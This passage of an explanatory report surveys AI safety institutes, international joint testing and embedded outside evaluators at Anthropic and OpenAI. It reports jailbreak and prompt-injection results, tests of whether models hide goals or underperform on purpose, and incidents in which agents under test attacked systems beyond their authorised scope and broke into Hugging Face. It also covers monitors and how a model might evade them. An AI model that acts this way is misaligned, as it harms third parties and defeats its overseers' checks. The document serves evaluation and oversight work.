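The biology tests showed how much tools can change a result. The American institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on practical research that experts with PhD-level training had also answered. Without tools, Sonnet did worse than the experts in most categories. With software for analysing DNA and protein sequences, it did slightly better than them on questions about sequences. The experts had used similar tools, so testing the model only without them would have made the comparison unfair and underestimated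 the model's ability.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that a jailbreak UK AISI had written for the previous version of Sonnet still worked on the new one, which complied with 77.8 per cent of harmful requests from a public set on the first attempt and 97.8 per cent within five attempts. A simple template raised compliance with harmful agent tasks from 12.9 to 84.4 per cent. UK AISI judged that the model's safeguards would not reliably stop a determined attacker, and added that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' systems.

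Anthropic released the model despite already having the initial findings. The decision is defensible, because a model that fails most apprentice-level hacking tasks cannot give a criminal much help even when it complies. But if the model had been more capable, no outside body could have delayed its release over the same finding.

The institutes wrote that readers should not take their results to mean that either model was "safe or appropriate for release". They gave several reasons. Testing time was short, and users would probably find better methods later. The tests cost much less than paying a person to do the same tasks, so a larger budget might have revealed more ability. None of the hacking tasks required the skill of a state-backed team, and only two required that of an expert. The version of o1 that the institutes received had trouble using tools and lacked some of the safeguards planned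 for release, so they made no claims about other versions.

### UK AISI

UK AISI grew quickly after its launch at Bletchley. By February 2024 it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford and hired 23 researchers since October. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, reports more than 30 technical researchers and announces an office in San Francisco, close to the companies it tests. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the American institute's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for UK AISI.

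Part of that money pays for software that other testers can use for free. UK AISI released Inspect, its program for building and running evaluations, as open source in spring 2024. Inspect sends a model its instructions, gives it tools, manages multi-turn conversations and can have a second model grade the answers. UK AISI later added dozens of ready-made evaluations, tools for isolating agents and a program for analysing transcripts. For the o1 test, the American institute rebuilt its 40 hacking challenges to use Inspect agents. Shared software makes it easier to repeat someone else's evaluation, but a fault in it would affect everyone who relies on it.

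UK AISI published little about individual models in its first two years. By December 2025 it had evaluated more than 30 models but had shared the results mainly within government and with the companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public analysis of how the results had changed over time. The report covers cybersecurity, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence on people, according to the UK government's factsheet on it, *AI Security Institute* (2025).

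In 2026 the institute published much more about named models, including some findings unwelcome to their makers. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it said the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September UK AISI published the simulations, described earlier, in which Astra attacked software outside the exercise far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's cyber filters were off during this test, so the result does not describe the product that customers use. Even so, the test gave the public a second measurement of the behaviour OpenAI had advertised, from a body with no stake in selling the model.

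UK AISI has also gained access, beyond what an ordinary pre-release test provides, to systems that customers never see. In July 2026 it described its red team's attacks on the monitors that AI companies use internally to catch misbehaving models.

Holding powerful models with their filters off is risky. In April 2026 UK AISI placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated environment on its research platform. The agent still worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its human operators and a timeline of some of its research. The more serious incident came in July, when agents under test acted against real people and organisations. OpenAI says the instructions had named the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits. The institute depends on developers' cooperation, but a developer that hands over an unfiltered model also depends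 on the institute's security.

UK AISI made its findings public on 4 August, a week after it stopped the test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October it published an account of the security changes it had made and the work that remained, then an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued its attack. Disclosing its own failures makes the institute more convincing when it asks companies for the same openness.

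### The American institute under three names

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The administration also made the centre the main federal contact for industry on testing commercial AI. The centre kept its core work of evaluating models for the risks of hacking and of biological and chemical weapons.

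In May 2026 the centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and announced that it had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. OpenAI and Anthropic were still taking part. Tom's Hardware described these five companies as all the major American laboratories, a list that omits Meta. The agreements allow tests in classified settings. Staff from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security.

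The centre said it had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on still unreleased models. Outsiders cannot check that number or judge how thorough the tests were. An evaluation could be a few days of standard questions or a month of expert work.

In April 2026 the centre hired Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director, but he lost the job after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Burns had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

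The public reports stopped as well. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre no longer published its findings on the safety of AI systems, and in November Associated Press reported that it was still publishing no research. At least one assessment did appear, in July, when UK AISI published a preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, conducted jointly with the American centre. The evaluation found that Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. Anybody can download an open-weight model like Kimi K3, so testers need no agreement with its developer and do not risk losing access by publishing the results.

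By autumn the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and control over it was moving to the White House. In October the news site The Information reported a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to CNA's summary of that report, Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official explained that coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor. In November two former government officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI.

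CAISI's $10 million budget limits what it can do, whoever directs it. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, the whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Divided among five companies, that would be eight testers per company to cover hacking, biology, chemistry and safeguards. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Congress has not passed any of the bills that would give CAISI permanent legal standing, so an administration could close it as easily as rename it, which has already happened once.

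### NIST's held-out data and DualChem

NIST has started to build tests whose answers developers cannot have seen. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models in selected areas on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Outsiders cannot help find faulty questions in a private test, so NIST will have to find them itself.

In October, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for government and industry, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem. It developed the benchmark under a research agreement with the American institute, announced in February 2025, and the government chose the subject. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions that experts selected and reviewers with PhD-level training checked. The questions cover procedures that could serve a legitimate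 chemist or somebody making a weapon, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, which are easy to recognise.

Scale ran about 30 leading models on the benchmark and reported that they answered roughly half of the questions correctly, while the best reached about 67 per cent. The models often judged the danger of a question differently from experts. They usually answered even when they recognised that a question had a possible harmful use. They did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, although Scale's researchers had expected them to.

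Scale produced these results on a test it designed, and it wants to sell the government more tests like it. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that the company could repeat the work in any field the government cares about. Other researchers cannot check the scores because the questions are not public. It would be sensible for CAISI to run the benchmark itself and publish the results.

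Scale also describes DualChem as a way to study uplift. Correct answers are weak evidence of uplift, as the biology trial with novices showed. Measuring uplift in chemistry would therefore take a similar trial with safe laboratory tasks.

### What the access is worth

The case for working quietly with companies is that it gives the institutes access and information they could not otherwise get. Developers have good commercial reasons to keep unreleased models secret, and would be less willing to share them if every result immediately became public. Some findings, such as a working jailbreak, are also dangerous to publish. Intelligence agencies can contribute what they know about real attackers only if the testing is partly classified.

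Critics object that voluntary access gives the tested company power over the tester. A company that dislikes an institute's conclusions could provide a weaker version next time, shorten the testing period or refuse access. The institute may then soften its findings without being asked. The published British work shows no clear sign of this. The 2024 reports stated bluntly that Sonnet's safeguards failed, and UK AISI contradicted OpenAI's description of Astra within a month of its release. This does not seem to have ended the relationship, since in December UK AISI reported new tests of Astra and its successor. However, the public record would not show whether findings had been softened or abandoned, so these examples cannot rule that out.

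Hiring from AI companies also brings the institutes closer to them. The people who best understand how to test an advanced model have often worked for a company that builds one. Burns lost the post because of where he had worked, even though he had given up his shares, which removed his most obvious financial conflict. A rule against hiring from the laboratories would protect an institute from bias but deprive it of much of its expertise. Requiring staff to sell their shares and stay out of decisions about a recent employer seems a better compromise.

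In the United States, critics worry as much about interference from politicians as from companies. Some told the Associated Press that officials close to the president might change or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues that treating model safety as a national security matter gives officials a justification for secrecy and pushes privacy, consumer protection and civil rights aside. Supporters of the move reply that a small office inside the Commerce Department has little influence, and that working near the president could bring it attention and money. Test results are more useful when they reach people who can act on them, especially now that CAISSI has a part in the administration's plans for testing models before deployment. But officials can receive results quickly without controlling whether the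 testers publish them.

Much of the conflict between keeping access to models and publishing results is about timing. An institute can withhold dangerous details indefinitely and still publish its methods and conclusions soon after a model's release. Both institutes did most of this for o1 within two weeks, and the American one later signed agreements with three more companies, so it is hard to argue that CAISI must stay silent to keep its access. The Associated Press compares CAISI with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, which publishes its data and also sets the safety standards that manufacturers must meet.

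## Joint testing and shared methods between countries

In their joint test of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in autumn 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes all gave the model the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, with eight worked examples and instructions to reason step by step. Their first scores still differed by more than five percentage points, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. The institutes also gave the model SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions can't be answered from the passage, to see whether it would make up answers.

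| Institute | GSM8K, first score | GSM8K, after checks | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | unchanged | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | unchanged | 82.7 |

The gap in mathematics came from differences in how the institutes set up the test. When they shared their code and logs, they found that their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text differently and allowed different numbers of tokens for reasoning. A model that runs out of tokens before it states its answer gets no credit, even if its reasoning is correct. Singapore updated its result, and most of the gap disappeared.

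The reading scores differed because the institutes had instructed the model differently. The American institute let it reason step by step and spent extra time improving its detailed instructions. The British and Singaporean institutes gave basic instructions, to which Singapore added four worked examples. The American score was 9.4 points above the British one, more than 13 times the sum of the two published margins of error, which do not account for the choice of instructions. The British score is a better guide to what a casual user would get, and the American score to what the model can do. If a law had required a score of 80 without specifying the instructions, Llama would have passed with the American instructions but not with the British ones.

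### The Network and its new name

The institutes ran this pilot for the International Network, whose ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Testing was a good subject for them to cooperate on because it gives decision-makers a shared language for AI safety, as *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) points out.

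In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new focus to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Britain became the Network's coordinator, a role that includes leading work on its guidance documents.

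The renaming did not change the ten members or give them any power over AI companies. The new name described what they were already doing, since all their joint tests had been about methods rather than whether a particular model was safe. They have published guidance since the renaming, but outside researchers could find no joint exercise published since July 2025.

The members give different reasons for taking part. Britain emphasises public trust, which it considers vital to the adoption of AI. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that American participation should promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". This difference matters little while the members discuss margins of error, but it would matter much more if they had to agree on which results should stop a release.

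### Ten languages

In the second exercise, published in February 2025, the members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the models, a third model graded the answers, and people who knew each language graded them again.

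Safeguards were generally slightly weaker in languages other than English, though privacy safeguards were weaker in English. The differences were largest for attacks meant to override a model's instructions. In Japan's own tests, these attacks succeeded against one model 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English, so testing only in English would have missed most of this weakness.

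The automatic grader missed many harmful answers. Human graders found 81 of one model's 400 Japanese answers unacceptable (20 per cent). The automatic grader found only 41 of these, which halved the apparent rate of harm to 10 per cent. For the other model, it found 11 of 30. It often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information. The human graders could see the automatic grades, which may have swayed them towards agreement, so the automatic grader may be less reliable than these figures suggest.

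Translation can also change what a question tests. One copyright prompt involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but Canada's graders noted that the poem had been out of copyright there since 2016. A grader could count some answers in Telugu, a language of southern India, as safe because they were so garbled, so a high safety score in such a language may only mean that the model cannot write it.

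Britain led a separate set of hacking tests on Mistral Large. The members agreed on instructions beforehand and all used Inspect, which made the results quicker to review than the pilot's, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

### Agents

Nine Network members, not including the United States, took part in the third exercise, which tested AI agents. The Network published the results at its meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, as the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports. Singapore led one half of the exercise, in which two models used simulated tools to attempt 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks, the user asked for help with fraud or for somebody else's data. In others, the request was harmless, but either a file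 or website the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction, or the request was too vague to carry out safely.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average for one model and 23 per cent for the other. The chatbots in the language exercise had averaged 85 and 74 per cent. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so this gap doesn't establish that agents are less safe than chatbots, though they may well be. An agent could also fail a vague but harmless task because it couldn't use the tools, and in English the agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of harmless tasks. The pass rate therefore mixes safety with competence. Seah and colleagues suggest reporting a separate rate for each type of situation.

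A high completion rate also would not show that an agent handles data safely. In another joint test, in which South Korea and Singapore gave agents 12 realistic tasks, the agents sometimes completed a task but mishandled data along the way, according to Singapore AISI.

Grading agents was harder than grading chatbots, because the grader had to judge a whole series of actions. Depending on the language, one automatic grader disagreed with people on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. In one task, the user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the automatic graders classified the request as harmless. People also disagreed with each other, for instance about whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without anonymising them.

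In the other half of the exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on hacking challenges, changing one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference, and doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens added almost no successes, although the pilot might have led one to expect large effects. These were small changes, tested on models that failed most of the harder challenges whatever the settings. McFadyen and colleagues later found that newer models gain a lot from higher token limits, so the token result should not be applied to them.

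Only temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, had a clear effect, and only on one model. According to the full report, Model E did worse at high temperatures and Model F was unaffected. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, reverses the two models, but the detailed results support the full report.

### Who gets to run the tests

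A country that takes part in a joint test may not be able to repeat it alone. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, compared the members' roles in all three exercises and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring method. The automatic graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's Kiswahili speakers were well placed to notice grading errors but had little control over the graders.

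Money does not fully explain this division of work, because Canada has no documented runs either. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the published records do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. They recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. Most of the tested models were open-weight, so access to those should be fairly easy to arrange, though somebody still has to pay for the computing.

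### What the members agree on

In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement, which appear in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Evaluators should:

- set a clear objective before testing;
- explain their methods so that others can, in principle, repeat the test;
- decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use;
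- check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts;
- describe each evaluation separately;
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists;
- state the uncertainty and make the test resemble real conditions;
- consider different languages and cultures.

The members and the companies they consulted had not settled whether an evaluation needs a risk model, an account of how the measured ability could lead to harm. They also left open what to measure first when money is short, how much to disclose, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole systems instead of models.

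Few researchers would object to any of the eight points. The question about risk models matters more for policy. An evaluation that informs a decision about danger should have a risk model, though some evaluations, such as a simple comparison of two models on a public benchmark, can do without one.

### The guidance on automated tests

In July 2026, the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is for evaluators outside the developer who use existing tests and let a program or another model grade the answers. They should first write down why they are testing, what exactly they want to measure and what they are leaving out. They should then choose a benchmark and justify the choice, checking that it is not too easy for the best models and that the models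 are unlikely to have seen the answers.

The guidance addresses the problem in the reading test. Evaluators should always score different models' answers in the same way, but they may adapt the instructions to each model to find the best it can do. Like METR, they tune the set-up on questions that don't count towards the final score. They use two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent to improve the set-up, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final score.

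These shares are a rule of thumb, and they leave few tasks for scoring when a test is small. Each language had 156 tasks in the agent exercise, so only 31 to 47 would remain for the final score. If a model succeeded half the time, its score would then have a standard error of 7 to 9 percentage points. An evaluator with few tasks has to choose between a better set-up and a more precise result.

Evaluators should start with a small trial, give the model several attempts at each question, and keep complete logs of both the model and the grader. They should record the model's version, the company hosting it, the version of the test code, all the settings, and whether safeguards were on. The host may serve a compressed copy of the model that performs worse, so the guidance recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores. People should also grade a sample of the answers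 to check the automatic grader.

The final report should include the margin of error, how the evaluators tried to improve the model's performance, and any sign in its output that it recognised the test. Records like these would have helped the three institutes find the cause of the gap in their mathematics results more easily.

The guidance doesn't cover how to build a new test or interpret the results. It also excludes agents, red teaming, safeguards, propensity, assessments that need specialist expertise, and human uplift trials. An evaluator could therefore follow all of it and still not know whether a model is dangerous. Starting with automated tests makes sense, because new evaluators will probably run them first. But some of the most important findings of 2026 came from the excluded kinds of test, including UK AISI's cyber ranges and the propensity tests that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1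 Astra.

The members plan to work on agents next. Singapore's institute has also answered one of the open questions more fully in a paper on testing whole systems. According to UK AISI, the institute recommends realistic test environments and a combination of fixed rules, model graders and human graders.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report summarises AI safety research for governments. According to UK AISI, Britain coordinated 30 countries to produce the first version, a survey of the scientific evidence on AI risk, in May 2024. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the project. Researchers draft the text from existing studies, and experts nominated by governments comment on it. The report makes no policy recommendations.

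The 2026 edition of the report, a project that governments helped to set up, warns that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use, partly because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The report's weakness is that it comes out only once a year. The 2026 edition appeared before UK AISI's tests of Mythos Preview and the summer's escapes from test environments, so officials who read only the annual report would have missed both.

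### China

China signed the Bletchley Declaration but does not belong to the Network. Its own institutions include the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese research bodies formed as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. The American aim of countering authoritarian influence makes Chinese membership unlikely. The Network's members can still test open-weight Chinese models, as Britain and the United States did with Kimi K3, and they have tested other models in Mandarin. But they have no joint exercise with a Chinese laboratory to check whether it gets the same results.

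In September 2026 China and the United States announced a dialogue on AI. A repeat of the Llama pilot would be a practical first project. The model and the questions were public, so neither side would have to reveal a secret.

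## Independent evaluators and auditors

Government institutes share outside testing with a few private organisations, many of them non-profits. Until 2026 the private organisations mainly tested finished models shortly before release. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let some of these outside evaluators work inside the companies.

### How evaluators earn their money

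METR relies on donations. It takes no payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, though they have given it free access and computing credits. Besides estimating time horizons, it now investigates incidents and reviews companies' risk reports.

Apollo Research specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo Research says that UK AISI hired it early on to develop tests for deception, and that it tested an OpenAI service for customising models before launch. Apollo Research (2024) told supporters that at the end of 2024 it was still looking for large recurring donations and that fundraising took up much of its leaders' time. It now also offers a monitoring product called Watcher.

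Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, is a security company that sells its services to AI developers. It tests how well models can attack simulated targets, and it advises on defences. In September 2025 it announced $80 million in venture funding.

A company like Irregular can grow with its sales, but its customers are the developers whose models it tests, so it could lose a client by publishing an unwelcome finding. A donor-funded evaluator avoids that risk, but can only hire as many people as its donors will support.

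### Evaluations and audits

An audit needs agreed criteria because it has to end in a judgement, for example that a company broke its own safety policy, whereas an evaluation can report what a model did without such criteria.

On 5 November 2026, METR published an evaluation and a review that is more like an audit. The evaluation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is closer to an audit because it compares Anthropic's models with the company's own early warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. "Plausible" is a weak verdict for an audit, and a more precise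 threshold might have allowed a firmer one.

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and because it allows either an auditor or an evaluator, a company can keep its promise without anyone judging whether its practices are good enough.

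### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to the system and read its outputs. White-box access adds the model's inner workings, including its weights (the trained parameters). Outside-the-box access covers the developer's code, data, documents and internal test results. The paper argues that white-box and outside-the-box access allow much closer scrutiny, and that auditors should always report what access they had. The table divides access more finely.

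| Access | What the evaluator can do | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Use the product and try to get round its safeguards | What a customer or an attacker could get from it |
| Interface without safeguards | Ask for harmful help with filters and refusals removed | A lower bound on the model's ability |
| Reasoning traces | Read what the model writes before it answers | Whether it cheated, recognised the test or planned to deceive, if the traces reflect what it is doing |
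| Weights | Retrain the model and inspect its internal calculations | A better estimate of hidden abilities, and some evidence of hidden aims |
| Internal documents, data and staff | Check training data and incident records, and interview employees | Whether training rewarded bad behaviour, and whether the company followed its own rules |

An evaluator can have one type of access from the lower rows of the table without the others. For example, anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, but its training data and the developer's incident records are rarely public.

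Researchers have since tested Casper and colleagues' claim in auditing games, in which one team gives a model a hidden flaw and other teams look for it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with the secret aim of exploiting errors in the program that scored its answers. Three teams with access to the weights and training data discovered this aim, but a fourth team, which could only query the model, did not. The result is only suggestive because just one team lacked that access, and it doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more.

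A later game showed that deep access, including access to a model's weights, is useful but also has limits. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a project led by UK AISI, a red team trained some models to underperform deliberately, and a second team tried to identify them. Black-box methods failed because the models imitated weaker ones. Retraining the models on correct answers restored their full ability, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been trained to underperform, so an improvement did not prove that a model was sandbagging.

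The timing of evaluators' access matters as much as its depth. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage inside the company long before its release, for instance by tampering with its successor. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and tests of the model alone cannot check those procedures.

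### Why independence is difficult

Like the government institutes, private evaluators depend on the developer for access and time. The developer usually also chooses the evaluator and has some control over what the evaluator publishes. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The same information about how a company trains its models can be commercially valuable and essential to judging the risk.

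Financial auditing has the same basic conflict of interest, because the audited company pays the auditor. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other services to it. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. In 2002 the US Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a board to inspect auditors, barred them from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of hiring them. Such rules help but do not guarantee a good audit. The German payments company Wirecard failed in 2020 when €1.9 billion it had reported holding turned out not to exist, although its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for years.

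A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that who pays auditors has a large effect on what they report. Industrial plants there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true figure was higher. For a random group of plants, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports that these auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and that the plants then polluted less.

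AI companies could pay into a similar fund, with an independent body choosing the evaluators. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organisations can do the work and the same ones already advise several developers. A fund would still stop a company from dropping an evaluator whose last report it disliked.

Current practice falls short of this. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for its work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture would probably not meet.

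An evaluator that takes no payment from AI companies can still have ties to them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. METR's November review is evidence that such ties do not stop it from disagreeing with Anthropic. But Gyges also objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, and that objection stands. By contrast, bank supervisors, whom Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei cited as a precedent for embedded evaluators, get their powers from the law.

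### Inside Anthropic

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started work.

Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models stayed off limits. Anthropic plans three tiers of access:

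- Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish.
- Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they may dispute in public.
- The top tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights. METR is in this tier.

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in the lowest tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

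The November assessment was an early test of these terms. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they cannot check whether METR interpreted it well. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

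### Inside OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | Subject | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports, from which OpenAI may redact confidential information |
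| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and a planned test of its monitors | METR sets its own priorities within the run and the agreed access |
| Transluce, a non-profit laboratory | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no payment; OpenAI approves the staff and may request redactions |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Results go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

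Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that Goodfire's task looks more like consultancy than outside scrutiny. He welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about it. This restriction is serious because the risks of internal use are a main reason for placing evaluators inside a company. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

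The assessors' contact with employees is also limited. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that Apollo can hold substantive conversations only with staff OpenAI has approved, and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. Apollo may publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

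Employees may be reluctant to talk in any case. Before the programme began, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

In early December Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said publicly that OpenAI was limiting the whole assessment to one part of a model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access, which was only initial, and that Apollo could ask for more, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused. Apollo's four questions include whether training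 rewarded subversion and whether models attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them. Data from training could help answer the first of these but could not answer the second.

That second question would be hard to answer even with full access. If a model attempted subversion in one of every 100,000 sessions, then by the rule of three an assessor would have to read about 300,000 randomly chosen sessions to have a 95 per cent chance of finding an attempt. Six people cannot read that many in four months, so they would have to rely on automated searches and on OpenAI's monitors, which a subversive model might have learned to evade.

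This problem had already come up in the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI, after initially being invited for two. There was so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports.

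The most useful term in these agreements is the evaluator's right to describe the agreement's limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential, and Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. If an evaluator cannot reach a conclusion and explains why, at least nobody can present its work as a favorable finding.

### Researchers without an invitation

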